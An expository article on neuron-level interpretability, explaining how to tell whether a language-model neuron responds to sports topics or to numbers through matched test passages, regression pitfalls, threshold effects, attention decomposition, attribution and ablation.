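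Precision also depends on the mix of texts. If half of the passages were about sport instead of 5 per cent, the number neuron's precision for "sports" would rise from 0.12 to 0.73. If none of the comparison texts contained numbers, its precision would be 1.00. Recall would stay at 0.80 in both cases.

### Texts where the cue and the label disagree

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether text classifiers rely on misleading cues. They trained two models, BERT and RoBERTa, to classify whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, second sentences with words such as "never" are more often contradictions, so a classifier might answer "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains one. They had GPT-4o propose cues of this kind as short programs that return true or false for any text, and selected ten whose association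 with an answer also held in a separate part of the data.

To screen these cues, they looked at texts that contain the cue but have a different correct answer. If a classifier relies on "never", it should still answer "contradiction" unusually often for texts that contain the word but are not contradictions. For each cue, they compared

rate with cue = P(classifier gives the associated answer | cue present, that answer wrong)

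with the rate at which the classifier gave that answer to texts without the cue. All ten cues passed the screen for both models.

Ravuru and Srivastava then edited texts to remove each cue without changing the correct answer. The edits confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT but only six for RoBERTa. Some cues may have passed the screen but failed the edit test because the screen used existing texts, and those with a cue can also differ from the others in other ways. The cue with the strongest association failed the edit test for both models, but that test used only 27 different texts, so it could have missed a real effect.

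The same screen works for neurons if we replace the classifier's answer with the neuron's activation. To check whether a supposed sports neuron responds to numbers, researchers would compare its activation on non-sports passages that contain numbers, such as share prices, and non-sports passages that don't. For a supposed number neuron, they would compare its activation on number-free passages about sports and about other subjects.

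If a neuron described as responding to sports is also active on share prices, the description is incomplete. The activity isn't a mistake, as it could be for a classifier, because a neuron has no correct output. A short program can check whether a passage contains digits, but not whether it is about sport, and Ravuru and Srivastava list topic among the things their method can't capture. People or another model have to label the topic, and they will make errors.

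### What can go wrong

Sports passages without numbers may be scarce. If 98 per cent of a sample of 500 match reports contain numbers, only ten do not. If the neuron's average activation has a standard deviation of 2 across passages, the standard error for those ten is 2/√10, or 0.63, compared with 0.20 for a hundred passages. A regression still gives a value for γ₁, but largely by extrapolating into a range with almost no data. Adding player profiles would help, though they differ from match reports in more than their numbers. Researchers could also use the opening words of match reports, before the first number. They would need to compare these with the opening words of other articles, because activation may also depend on position in the text.

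Wrong topic labels can be more damaging than they look. Suppose a neuron averages 4.0 on sport and 0.5 elsewhere, regardless of numbers. In the same 10,000 passages as before, the labeller correctly identifies all 500 sports passages but also labels 190 of the other 9,500, or 2 per cent, as sport.

| Passages labelled "sports" | Really sports | Wrongly labelled | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|
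| With numbers | 400 | 57 | 3.56 |
| Without numbers | 100 | 133 | 2.00 |

Most of the number-free passages labelled "sports" are not about sport. This mislabelling makes numbers seem to raise the neuron's activation by 1.56 within sports and not at all outside it, as if the neuron responded to numbers only in sports passages. Checking all 690 passages labelled "sports" by hand would correct the result.

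Controlling for a poorly measured variable can leave a false effect, and a bigger sample would not remove it. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the actual temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which measured the temperature poorly, reduced it only to 0.33. More data makes such a false effect easier to detect and therefore easier to mistake for a real one. In one of their cases, with 30,000 observations and fairly reliable measurements, the test gave false positives 25 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent. Studies of neurons often use far more than 30,000 tokens.

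Tokens from the same document are not independent evidence, either. If one article about a cup final activates the neuron throughout, its 500 tokens are closer to one observation than to 500. With m tokens from each document and a correlation of ρ between the activations of any two of them, n tokens are worth about

effective sample = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 100 documents of 500 tokens each and a within-document correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the 50,000 tokens provide about as much evidence as 980 independent tokens. Researchers can avoid overstating their evidence by averaging over each document before comparing topics. Ravuru and Srivastava similarly counted an original text only once when they had several edits of it. Gurnee and colleagues used no person's name more than three times in a dataset, so that a few famous athletes could not determine the result.

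The neuron may also respond to something that nobody measured, such as names, past-tense verbs or the layout of a table. League tables combine sport with numbers, so a neuron that responds to tables could have a large γ₃. Researchers can add such properties to the regression, but only if they have enough passages in which each one varies separately from the rest. Some regressions select properties automatically by shrinking most coefficients to zero. This method chooses arbitrarily among correlated properties, as *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes in discussing probes, so it might keep numbers and drop names.

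Matching has the same limitation. *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods* (2021) explains that matching on text is generally biased when the true cause is unobserved, unless the text contains enough information to stand in for it. Armstrong and colleagues found an unexpected cause in a pilot experiment where they gave the models multiple-choice questions with the answer options included. The models' activity at the last token depended on which answer letter the model was about to predict, not on the subject of the question, so they removed the answer options for the main experiment.

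## Writing test texts that vary sports and numbers separately

Few match reports lack numbers, so researchers can write their own passages, changing the numbers and leaving almost everything else alone. The basic experiment uses four versions of each passage. Two are about sport and two are about another subject, and one of each pair contains numbers.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes a similar design for studying how small language models represent true statements. Its sentences come in pairs that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". If the false sentences had contained "not", a response to negation would have looked like a response to falsehood. The study therefore keeps negation out of the pairs and varies it separately in a two-by-two design.

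### One set of four passages

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Sport, with numbers | The striker trained all week at the club. She scored 12 goals in 30 games, and the coach told her family about it afterwards. |
| Sport, without numbers | The striker trained all week at the club. She scored lovely goals in local games, and the coach told her family about it afterwards. |
| Other, with numbers | The painter worked all week at the studio. She sold 12 prints in 30 shops, and the teacher told her family about it afterwards. |
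| Other, without numbers | The painter worked all week at the studio. She sold lovely prints in local shops, and the teacher told her family about it afterwards. |

Each passage has 24 words and the same sentence structure. Removing the numbers changes only two words, "12" and "30", and changing the topic changes seven others. All four passages end with "told her family about it afterwards", which has no particular connection to sport or numbers, so researchers can compare the neuron's activation on identical words at the same position.

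The accounts of the sports neuron predict different activations on those closing words. The number account here is that the neuron responds to numbers earlier in the text.

| Account | Sport, with numbers | Sport, without | Other, with numbers | Other, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic alone | High | High | Low | Low |
| Numbers alone | High | Low | High | Low |
| Numbers within sports | High | Low | Low | Low |
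| Separate causes | Highest | High | High | Low |

A neuron that responds only when the current token is a number would be inactive on the closing words of all four passages. Researchers would detect it by comparing its activation on "12" and "30" with its activation on "lovely" and "local".

The four passages are less useful for testing whether the neuron responds when a number is likely to come next. The two striker passages are identical up to "She scored", and the model processes text from left to right, so at that point it gives a number the same probability in both. Researchers would need another pair of passages, one where a number is likely to come next and one where it is unlikely.

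A single set also can't separate the topic from its vocabulary. A neuron that stays active for a while after the word "coach" would match the predictions for a sports neuron. Researchers need many sets, covering different sports and different non-sports subjects, including contests such as elections. Some sets should leave out the most obvious sports words.

### Two possible results

Call the average activations a, b, c and d, in the order of the columns above. Three quantities summarise them:

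topic effect = [(a − c) + (b − d)] / 2

number effect = [(a − b) + (c − d)] / 2

interaction = (a − b) − (c − d)

The topic effect is the average difference between sports passages and passages on other subjects, and the number effect is the average difference between passages with and without numbers. The interaction is how much larger the number effect is in sports passages than in the others. The averages in this table are invented.

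| Result | a | b | c | d | Topic effect | Number effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly topic | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Combination | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

In the "mostly topic" result, the neuron responds mainly to sport. Numbers raise its activation by 0.6 in sports passages and by 0.4 in the others, so they have a small effect of their own. "Sports neuron" would be a reasonable but incomplete label.

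The "combination" result is easier to misread. Sport alone or numbers alone raises the activation by only 0.1, but the topic and number effects are both 1.8 because each is calculated from an average that includes the passage with both. A reader who saw only these two effects could conclude that sport and numbers each activate the neuron. When the interaction is this large, researchers should look at the four averages before interpreting the other two effects. A regression like the one for ordinary text would avoid this confusion, because its coefficients for sport and numbers would both be 0.1.

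### The threshold trap

Even a large interaction doesn't prove that the model represents "numbers in a sports text" as such. If sport and numbers each add 2 to the neuron's pre-activation and the bias is −3, the total is above zero only for the passage with both.

| Passage | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Sport, with numbers | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 0.84 |
| Sport, without numbers | 2 − 3 = −1 | −0.16 |
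| Other, with numbers | 2 − 3 = −1 | −0.16 |
| Other, without numbers | −3 | 0.00 |

The interaction is about 1.2 in the activations and zero in the pre-activations, where numbers add 2 whatever the subject. The neuron adds separate signals for sports and numbers, and its high threshold creates the interaction. Someone who saw only the activations might wrongly conclude that the neuron was responding to sports statistics recognised by an earlier layer.

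These two explanations make different predictions about other texts. If a long, detailed match report with no numbers produces a sports trace of 4 instead of 2, the pre-activation is 4 − 3 = 1, and the neuron becomes active. A neuron that responds to an earlier layer's representation of sports statistics should stay inactive, however detailed the report is.

Researchers should record both the pre-activation and the activation at every token. A large interaction between sport and numbers in the pre-activations suggests that the model combined them before this neuron. A small interaction may instead arise because the model rescales each token's vector before applying the neuron's weights, so a strong number signal can slightly shrink the sport signal in the same vector.

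The threshold probably can't explain the "combination" result above. If every passage had exactly the average activation for its version, the pre-activations would be about 4.0, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.56, and the interaction would still be 3.2. But real averages usually include passages with very different activations, so researchers can't calculate the pre-activations from them and need the recorded values.

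### Changing the numbers

If the four versions show that numbers matter, further edits can show which property of the numbers activates the neuron. The simplest edit is to spell the numbers out, as in "She scored twelve goals in thirty games". The neuron should stay about as active if it responds to quantities, but become less active if it responds to digits. The result may well be in between, because Wu and colleagues found neurons whose responses to numerals and number words were only partly alike.

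Researchers can also change the size of the numbers, for example from "12 goals in 30 games" to "42 goals in 80 games", and make the same change in the painter passage. If the activation changes by the same amount in both, the neuron probably responds to the size of the numbers regardless of the subject. The new numbers have to be plausible, because "112 goals in 30 games" would be strange as well as large.

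Changing a number's value also changes its digits. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) found that models' judgements of how similar two numbers are reflect both their values and their written characters. Telling the model whether to treat the digits as a number or as text reduced this mixing but did not remove it. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing 101 with 99, which is close in value but shares no digits with it, and with 901, which is far from it in value but shares two of its three digits.

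The same digits can also identify a team or player, as in the San Francisco 49ers or a shirt number. If the neuron is active on "the 49ers" but not on "49 points", it may be responding to team names.

Sports reports contain dates as well as scores, and a neuron may respond to only one of them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists automatically generated labels for neurons involved in tasks such as adding two numbers. One label begins "years and dates", another begins "numbers or statistics", and a third mentions words that represent numbers. These labels are a good reason to test each kind of number separately. A test could compare "They won 21-14 at home" with "They won in 2014 at home", and include dates and other figures in the non-sports passages too.

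### Changing the order of the text

Some edits test whether the neuron responds to sports vocabulary or to a coherent description of a sporting event. Researchers can shuffle the words before the shared ending but keep "12" and "30" where they were. The neuron should stay active if it responds to vocabulary, because "striker", "club" and "goals" are all still there, but its activation should fall if it needs a coherent description.

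The neuron's activation could also fall because the model processes scrambled text differently in general. To check this, researchers can shuffle the same passages and record a neuron they already know responds to a single word, such as "coach". If that neuron's activation on its word also falls, the shuffling has probably disturbed more than the topic.

Researchers can also learn from the words before the first number without editing the passages. If the neuron is active at "club" in the striker passage but inactive at "studio" in the painter passage, a number in the text can't have caused the difference, because none has appeared yet. The difference could still come from the model predicting a number. To test this, researchers can check how much probability the model assigns to a number at each of these words, and look for words where the neuron is active even though a number is very unlikely.

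The activations in the two striker passages should be identical up to "She scored", apart from tiny rounding differences. If they aren't, the researchers made a mistake in recording or aligning the tokens.

Test texts can also vary where the numbers appear. "In 30 games she scored 12 goals" has a number near the start, while "She scored often, and finished the season with 12 goals" has its only number near the end. A neuron that responds to numbers earlier in the text should become active sooner in the first sentence. The position of the numbers should have much less effect on a neuron that responds to sport.

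### Natural wording and equal tokens

Removing numbers can make a sports passage sound odd or turn it into a different kind of writing. A match report without a score reads more like a player profile, and the neuron may respond to that change. Researchers can measure the model's loss on each version, which is how poorly the model predicts the text, and drop sets in which one version has a much higher loss than the others. They should also check for words that still express quantities after the digits are removed, such as "hat-trick", "double" or "a dozen".

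Very simple templates avoid some of these problems, but results from them may not apply to ordinary prose. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) trained probes to read a number's value from a model's activity. Probes trained on numbers in natural language also worked on artificial mathematical text, but those trained on the mathematical text worked poorly on natural language. Probes can use many units at once, so the result may not hold for single neurons, but it suggests that the test passages should be varied and read like real sentences.

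Passages with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. If "striker" were two tokens and "painter" one, every later word in the striker passage would be one position further along, and a neuron that responds to position could seem to respond to sport. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) dealt with this by replacing some nouns in its test sentences with single-token nouns, changing "pumpkin" to "stone" and "proprietor" to "owner", for example. Token counts can also differ between ways of writing a number, since a spelled-out number such as "ninety-eight" usually takes more tokens than "98". Tokenizers differ too, so passages with equal token counts in GPT-2 may not have equal counts in Llama.

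### How many sets, and which to hold out

The interaction takes far more data to measure than the other two effects. Suppose that activations have a standard deviation of σ within each version, that any two versions of the same passage have a correlation of ρ, and that there are n sets. The standard errors are then

topic or number effect: σ · √[(1 − ρ) / n]

interaction: 2σ · √[(1 − ρ) / n]

The interaction's standard error is twice that of the topic and number effects, so measuring it as precisely takes four times as many sets. With σ = 2, ρ = 0 and 100 sets, the standard error is 0.2 for the topic and number effects and 0.4 for the interaction. In the "mostly topic" result, the topic effect of 3.1 would be very clear and the number effect of 0.5 fairly clear, but the interaction of 0.2 would be only half a standard error from zero.

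Close matching helps because it raises ρ. To get a standard error of 0.1 for the interaction, researchers would need 1,600 sets at ρ = 0, but only 400 at ρ = 0.75.

A hundred copies of the striker passage with different numbers would provide little more evidence than one, as with tokens from a single article. Huang and Liu allowed for this kind of repetition when they measured how often a model chose 17. They collected 32 replies to each of 16 wordings, 512 in total, and calculated the uncertainty by resampling the wordings instead of the replies. The share of 17s rose by an estimated 0.75, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.56 to 0.92. The interval is wide for 512 replies because it realistically reflects the use of only 16 wordings.

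Researchers also need to test the neuron on passages that they didn't use to choose it. If they search thousands of neurons for the one with the largest topic effect, the size of that effect will be partly due to chance. Wu and colleagues measured this for neurons that seemed to respond to particular concepts, such as a city or a person. In a representative model, a neuron's activations on its own concept and on other text differed by about 6 standard deviations on the sentences used to select it, and by about 2 on new sentences. For several concepts, the difference on new sentences was smaller than the same procedure produced for made-up concepts.

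All four versions of a passage should go into the same group, either for choosing the neuron or for testing it. Otherwise, one striker passage could help to select the neuron and another could test it, so the test would partly reuse the same words. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a study of neurons that help to detect false answers, groups its pairs of true and false answers so that all pairs sharing a source fact stay together. Holding out whole sports is stricter still. If a neuron chosen on football and basketball responds to sport in general, it should also respond to rowing.

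For the same reason, the disputed neuron's texts on Neuronpedia can suggest what to test but can't count as test results.

### Similar tests on features and brain regions

No published study seems to vary topic and numbers separately and record individual neurons in a language model, although one could easily have gone unnoticed in such a large literature. The closest work on numbers compares arithmetic with language in general. Kisako and colleagues made this comparison using whole vectors, and *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) concerns the same contrast. That contrast does not separate a sports report with numbers from one without them.

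Researchers have run similar tests for other suspected confounds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied sparse-autoencoder features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on general web text. Such reasoning is full of words like "wait" and "but", much as match reports are full of scores. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, the team took the 100 features with the largest difference in activity and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into text without reasoning. This made 45 to 90 per cent of the features significantly more active.

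That range includes small effects, because the team divided each increase by the standard deviation of the activations and counted any result of at least 0.2. They also tried several ways of inserting the tokens and used the strongest result for each feature. Large increases, which they defined as at least 0.8, were less common. In the 14 combinations they describe in most detail, between 23 and 66 of each 100 features had a large increase.

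The team then had Gemini 3 Pro write counterexamples for 248 features that had passed the insertion test. Some were texts without reasoning meant to activate the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning meant not to activate it. By the team's criteria, none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature. But Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature, so it might have found exceptions to almost any short label, and it also made the final classification. The insertion results are better evidence that cue words matter.

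The equivalent tests for the sports neuron would be to add scores to an article about painting and to rewrite a match report without numbers. If the neuron is active on both texts, neither "sports" nor "numbers" fully describes what it responds to.

Brain researchers face the same problem with pictures. A region that responds strongly to photographs of surfing may be responding to water, to people or to the surfer's pose. In May 2026, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues introduced BrainTRACE in *From Activation to Specificity* to tell these apart. For each of 260 visual concepts, AI models generate pictures of the concept, then edit some of them to remove it without changing the rest of the scene. They also generate pictures of related things, such as a beach or a wave for surfing, and another model checks that the concept is absent.

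The brain responses to these generated pictures were predicted rather than measured in a scanner. A separate model, trained on scans of people viewing photographs, predicted how each voxel, or small volume of the brain, would respond. BrainTRACE compares the predicted response to the concept with the responses to the edited and related pictures, using the ones that activate the voxel most. It also checks its findings against real scans where suitable photographs exist.

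In one person's data, Golbari and colleagues tested brain regions that an earlier method had selected for their strong responses to a concept. About 70 per cent failed because they responded at least as strongly to pictures without the concept. The team's method, BrainTRACE, selects regions by how specific their responses are, and it reduced the false-positive rate from 73.4 to 23 per cent. These percentages appear to be shares of all 260 concepts, and BrainTRACE selected no region for about 38 per cent of them. About 37 per cent of the regions it did select failed, which is still a large improvement.

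The 70 per cent figure probably overstates the problem with the earlier method. The test compares the average response to the concept with the strongest responses to other pictures, so a region could fail even if it usually preferred the concept. The earlier method also did better on real scans. On the 50 best concepts, averaged over four people, its regions scored −0.44 against related pictures with predicted responses and 0.27 with measured ones. BrainTRACE's regions scored 0.62 with predicted responses and 0.71 with measured ones.

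BrainTRACE can rule out only the alternatives it tests, as Golbari and colleagues acknowledge. Some of its remaining errors involved broad properties such as sky and reflections, because the image models often failed to leave them out of the comparison pictures. A language model asked for a sports report without numbers could make the same kind of mistake by writing that a player scored "a brace", which means two goals.

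*Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories* (2024) describes a method that uses newly written text. A language model summarises the phrases that are predicted to activate a brain voxel most, then writes new paragraphs to fit the summary, and researchers test whether the voxel responds to them. New text alone would not show whether a neuron responds to sports or to numbers, because paragraphs written to fit "sports" would probably contain scores, which would also activate a number neuron.

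### Agents that write test texts

Writing and checking hundreds of passages by hand is slow, and several teams have built agents that do much of this work. An agent here is a language model that can run experiments, look at the results and decide what to try next. Similar agents exist for image models, and the one described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can edit a picture to change one property at a time.

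Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *SAGE*, for sparse-autoencoder features. GPT-5 proposes four explanations for a feature, writes texts to test them, and then accepts, rejects or revises each explanation based on the activations. Neuronpedia's label for one feature was negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", which did not activate the feature, and narrowed the label to "can't". For another feature, it confirmed that locks in computer code activated the feature and door locks did not.

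SAGE's labels were better than Neuronpedia's for writing new texts that activated the feature, in a test on a random sample of ten features from each of four layers in three models. In the deepest layer tested of GPT-OSS-20b, the score was 0.12 with Neuronpedia's labels and 0.67 with SAGE's. SAGE's labels were only a little better for predicting activations on existing text, with gains between 0 and 0.18.

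For the disputed neuron, the useful tests would be those that an explanation might fail, like SAGE's sentence about a door.

InterpAgent, the system described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), tests each hypothesis about a feature by writing 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched texts that should not. It scores the competing hypotheses on seven measures and revises them over several rounds. If different explanations score about equally well, it reports all of them and marks the feature as polysemantic.

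One feature's original label was about understanding technology and troubleshooting. InterpAgent found that informal French was the main cause of the feature's activity, although the revised labels still mention technology. This resembles the sports problem because the original texts combined a subject with another property, and the first label mentioned only the subject.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label beat the original for 79 per cent of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each comparison included up to four revised labels and only one original. With four revised labels, a revised label would win 80 per cent of the time by chance if all five labels were equally good. With GPT-4o mini, revised labels won only 64 per cent of the time, and the original won more often than the label from any single round of revision. These win rates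 don't show that revision improves a typical label, even if it clearly helped in the French example.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also applied InterpAgent to neurons, in a small-scale test on a transformer trained to have few active connections. InterpAgent found neurons for different kinds of Python syntax, including some that other researchers had already identified by hand. Ordinary models such as GPT-2 have much denser connections, so their neurons may be harder to explain.

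Matched texts help test the "sports" label only if the agent matches them on the right property, in this case whether they contain numbers. Comparing twelve match reports with scores to twelve articles about painting without numbers would support the label "sports" even if the neuron responded only to numbers. The agent could instead write 24 texts as six sets of four: sports with numbers, sports without numbers, painting with numbers and painting without numbers. Six sets are too few to measure a small interaction between topic and numbers, but they could reveal a large mistake in the label.

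Agents also need to write down a prediction before they see the result, because almost any pattern of activations can seem to fit a flexible explanation. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) proposes three to five hypotheses in each round and gives a reason for each experiment. The agent in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) goes further by writing down the result its hypothesis predicts before running a test. For the sports neuron, an agent could fill in the table of predictions for each account before running the four passages through the model.

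## Tracing what drives the neuron and what it changes

Test passages can show that a neuron is more active after "coach" than after "12". To find out why, researchers can trace which tokens and earlier neurons raise its pre-activation. They can also silence the neuron and see which of the model's predictions get worse. The results can differ, because a neuron that responds to sports may help the model predict numbers.

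### How context reaches a first-layer neuron

Tracing is easiest in GPT-2's first layer, where the surrounding text can affect a neuron only through a single attention step. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson uses this fact to work out which words in a text activate a neuron, almost entirely from the model's weights.

In GPT-2 Small, the attention step has 12 parts, called heads, each with its own attention weights. Gibson approximates the weights in the first layer as

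weight on position i ≈ pᵢ · g(xᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ · g(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, pᵢ is how much the head favours that position regardless of the token, and g(xᵢ) is how much it favours that token wherever it appears. Both also depend on the current token, which Gibson fixed at "the". On random web texts, the approximation typically put about 5 per cent of a head's attention on the wrong positions.

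The denominator makes tracing difficult because it depends on the whole text. Adding "quarterback" to a passage changes the weight on every other token, so no token has a fixed effect on the neuron. Gibson therefore used only six heads, whose attention is spread over a long stretch of text and depends only weakly on what the tokens are. In these heads the denominator is an average over many tokens, so it should be similar from one text to another.

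A simple model shows why. If the tokens were independent and g(x) had variance v, the denominator would have variance v · Σpᵢ². For a head that spreads its attention equally over 500 positions, Σpᵢ² is 1/500, so the denominator's standard deviation is about 22 times smaller than that of g for a single token. For a head that splits its attention equally between two positions, it is only 1.4 times smaller.

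Real tokens are not independent, so Gibson also checked 1,000 web texts. The denominators clustered around a central value, but less tightly in three heads that to varying degrees favour very common words such as "the". Computer code, which uses such words at an unusual rate, produced outliers in two of the heads.

Gibson then took the denominators from one ordinary passage, the "calibration text", and used them for all other texts. This gives every token t in the vocabulary a fixed contribution to neuron j:

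cⱼ(t) = Σₕ gₕ(t) · (vₕ(t) · wⱼ) / (s · Dₕ)

The sum runs over the six heads. vₕ(t) is the vector that head h would add if it attended only to t, and wⱼ is the neuron's input weights. Dₕ is the head's denominator on the calibration text, and s is the scale by which the model divides the vector before the feed-forward step. The contribution of "coach" is large if the vectors that the heads add from "coach" point in the direction of the neuron's input weights.

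The six heads have similar position weights, so Gibson used one set for all of them. Together, the heads then add approximately this much to the neuron's pre-activation:

input from context ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ · cⱼ(xᵢ)

Each token in the text adds one term to this sum. The table shows the calculation for two invented neurons on the words "coach praised players for 30 of the".

| | coach | praised | players | for | 30 | of | the | Weighted sum |
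|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position weight | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | |
| Contribution to neuron A | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Contribution to neuron B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |

Neuron A receives 0.08 × 9 + 0.12 × 4 = 1.20 from the two sports words, and neuron B receives 0.16 × 7.5 = 1.20 from the number. Someone who recorded only their activations on this text could not tell them apart.

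The formula also limits how a first-layer neuron can respond to numbers in sports text. As far as the approximation holds, "30" makes the same contribution in a match report as in a report on share prices, so these heads can't supply a separate signal for sports scores. A neuron could still need both sports words and numbers to activate, but only because its threshold is too high for either to reach alone.

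Gibson compared the approximation with the heads' actual contributions on 1,000 web texts. For the median neuron, the two correlated at 0.95, and the approximation left about 14 per cent of the variation unexplained. It was less accurate on unusual texts. For a neuron that responds to religious writing, it consistently underestimated the contribution from the Bible, which has an unusual share of very common words.

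### A sports neuron with no digits on its list

To find neurons that depend on context, Gibson ranked tokens by the absolute size of their contribution to each first-layer neuron, and kept the neurons whose 20th-largest contribution was above 5.0. DeepSeek R1, a language model, then labelled the neurons from lists of their top 50 tokens.

It labelled neuron 65 "Sports Fandom". The neuron's top 50 tokens include "players", "fans", "coach", "football", "quarterback", "roster" and "ESPN", and none contains a digit. This is good evidence that a GPT-2 neuron can respond to sports words without numbers. The token list also avoids the main weakness of highest-activating texts, because "coach" adds to the neuron's input whether or not there is a score nearby.

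"Sports Fandom" may still be too simple a description. The list of tokens starts with "And" and includes "Thanks", "gonna", "Yeah", "Reddit", "tweeted" and several swear words. The neuron may respond to the way fans write online as much as to sport. If so, an excited post about a film might activate it more than a sober match report.

Gibson's appendix contains other sports neurons, including ones for American football and racing. Neuron 1408 combines football words such as "goals" and "penalty" with "£", "favour" and "centre", so it may respond partly to British English. The football feature on Neuronpedia similarly promotes British spelling.

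Neuron 2492 is more like the one in the Neuronpedia dispute. DeepSeek R1 labelled it "Financial Statistics", and its top tokens include "average", "median", "earnings" and "income". But they also include "stats", "assists" and "Kills", which are more typical of sports and video games. Again, none of the top tokens contains a digit. Most of these words usually appear close to figures, so the neuron's highest-activating texts are probably full of numbers. "Words around numbers" would describe such a neuron fairly if it meant that the neuron responds to the words and not to the numbers.

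The appendix lists top tokens for more than a hundred neurons, and "1016" appears to be the only token with digits. It contributes to a neuron for academic research, probably because the identifiers of many journal articles begin with "10.1016". A few numbers written as words, such as "twelve", "twenty" and "thirty", appear on another neuron's list with "thou" and "unto", which suggests that neuron responds to old-fashioned prose.

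The first layer may still have number neurons. Gibson told DeepSeek R1 to leave out neurons with many "glitch tokens", described as tokens that don't seem like common words or that start without a space. A neuron whose top tokens were "112", "98" and "47" could easily fit that description.

Numbers could also affect the "Sports Fandom" neuron without appearing on its list, because the list doesn't account for how often each token occurs. Suppose each sports word contributes 8 and each numeral contributes 2, and a match report of 100 tokens contains three sports words and 20 numerals. With equal position weights, the sports words add 3 × 8 / 100 = 0.24 to the neuron's input, and the numerals add 20 × 2 / 100 = 0.40. Most of the input from context would then come from numerals, even if all of them ranked far below the top 50. To check this, researchers would need the contributions of all the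 numerals in the vocabulary.

The method is also limited to one meaning of "words around numbers", a response to numbers spread over a longer stretch of text. It holds the current token at "the", so it can't find a neuron that responds when the current token is a number. It leaves out the heads that focus on nearby positions, which are the most likely source of information about a number one or two tokens back.

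Models such as Llama and Pythia are harder to analyse in this way because of how they represent position. A head in these models might attend more to one token than another at some positions and do the reverse at others, so it may not be possible to separate the effect of position on its attention from the effect of the token.

### Tracing inputs in later layers

After the first layer, a token no longer has a fixed contribution. The vector at "coach" already contains information from other positions, along with the outputs of earlier neurons. But researchers can estimate how much an earlier neuron contributes on a particular text. This is called attribution, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applies it to individual neurons:

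attribution of neuron u = [aᵤ(x) − aᵤ(x′)] · ∂m/∂aᵤ

Here aᵤ(x) is neuron u's activation on the text under study, and aᵤ(x′) is its activation on a comparison text, or zero if there is no comparison text. The quantity to explain, m, can be the model's preference for one next token over another or the input to a later neuron. The derivative ∂m/∂aᵤ is the rate at which m changes with neuron u's activation.

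For the disputed neuron, x and x′ could be the striker passages with and without numbers, and m the neuron's pre-activation. Suppose an earlier neuron has an activation of 3.0 on the passage with numbers and 0.5 on the one without, and each unit of its activation raises m by 0.4. Its attribution is (3.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 1.0. If the numbers raise m by 1.2 in total, 1.0 of that increase passes through the earlier neuron.

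Tracing the pre-activation is better than tracing the activation, because GELU is almost flat well below zero. If the disputed neuron is inactive, tracing its activation would give every input an attribution close to zero, including inputs that had brought the neuron close to its threshold.

Derivatives in a deep network can be unreliable for predicting the effects of larger changes, so the study simplifies some steps when calculating derivatives. For example, it holds each head's attention weights fixed at their values on the text. This makes attributions add up correctly from layer to layer, but the calculation misses any effect a number has on the neuron by changing where a head attends.

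The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, which had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The parents". They kept the neurons with the highest attributions and replaced the other neurons' activations with averages. With only about 200 neurons intact, the model preferred the correct verb almost as strongly as before. Sport might involve many more neurons, since choosing between "is" and "are" is a narrow task and the study used simple, templated sentences.

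Attribution may also only shift the question to an earlier neuron. If the largest contributor to the disputed neuron is an earlier one labeled "numbers or statistics", that label could be wrong too. Researchers can avoid relying on labels by tracing attribution back to the tokens and adding it up separately for sports words and numerals.

### Silencing the neuron

To learn what the neuron does for the model, which tracing its inputs doesn't show, researchers can silence it and measure how much the model's loss rises. At each token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If silencing the neuron lowers the probability of "112" from 0.10 to 0.05, the loss there rises from 2.30 to 3.00.

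The studies that silenced context neurons or topic sets mostly compared one kind of text with another. For a possible sports neuron, researchers should also measure the loss separately for each kind of predicted token. The table shows where silencing each of four kinds of neuron should raise the loss, if all the passages contain numbers. An example of a sports word in non-sports text is "coach" in a court report.

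| Where the neuron is active | What it makes more likely | Sports words in sports text | Numerals in sports text | Sports words in other text | Numerals in other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports text | Sports words | Rises | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Sports text | Numerals | Little change | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| After numbers | Sports words | Rises | Little change | Rises | Little change |
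| After numbers | Numerals | Little change | Rises | Little change | Rises |

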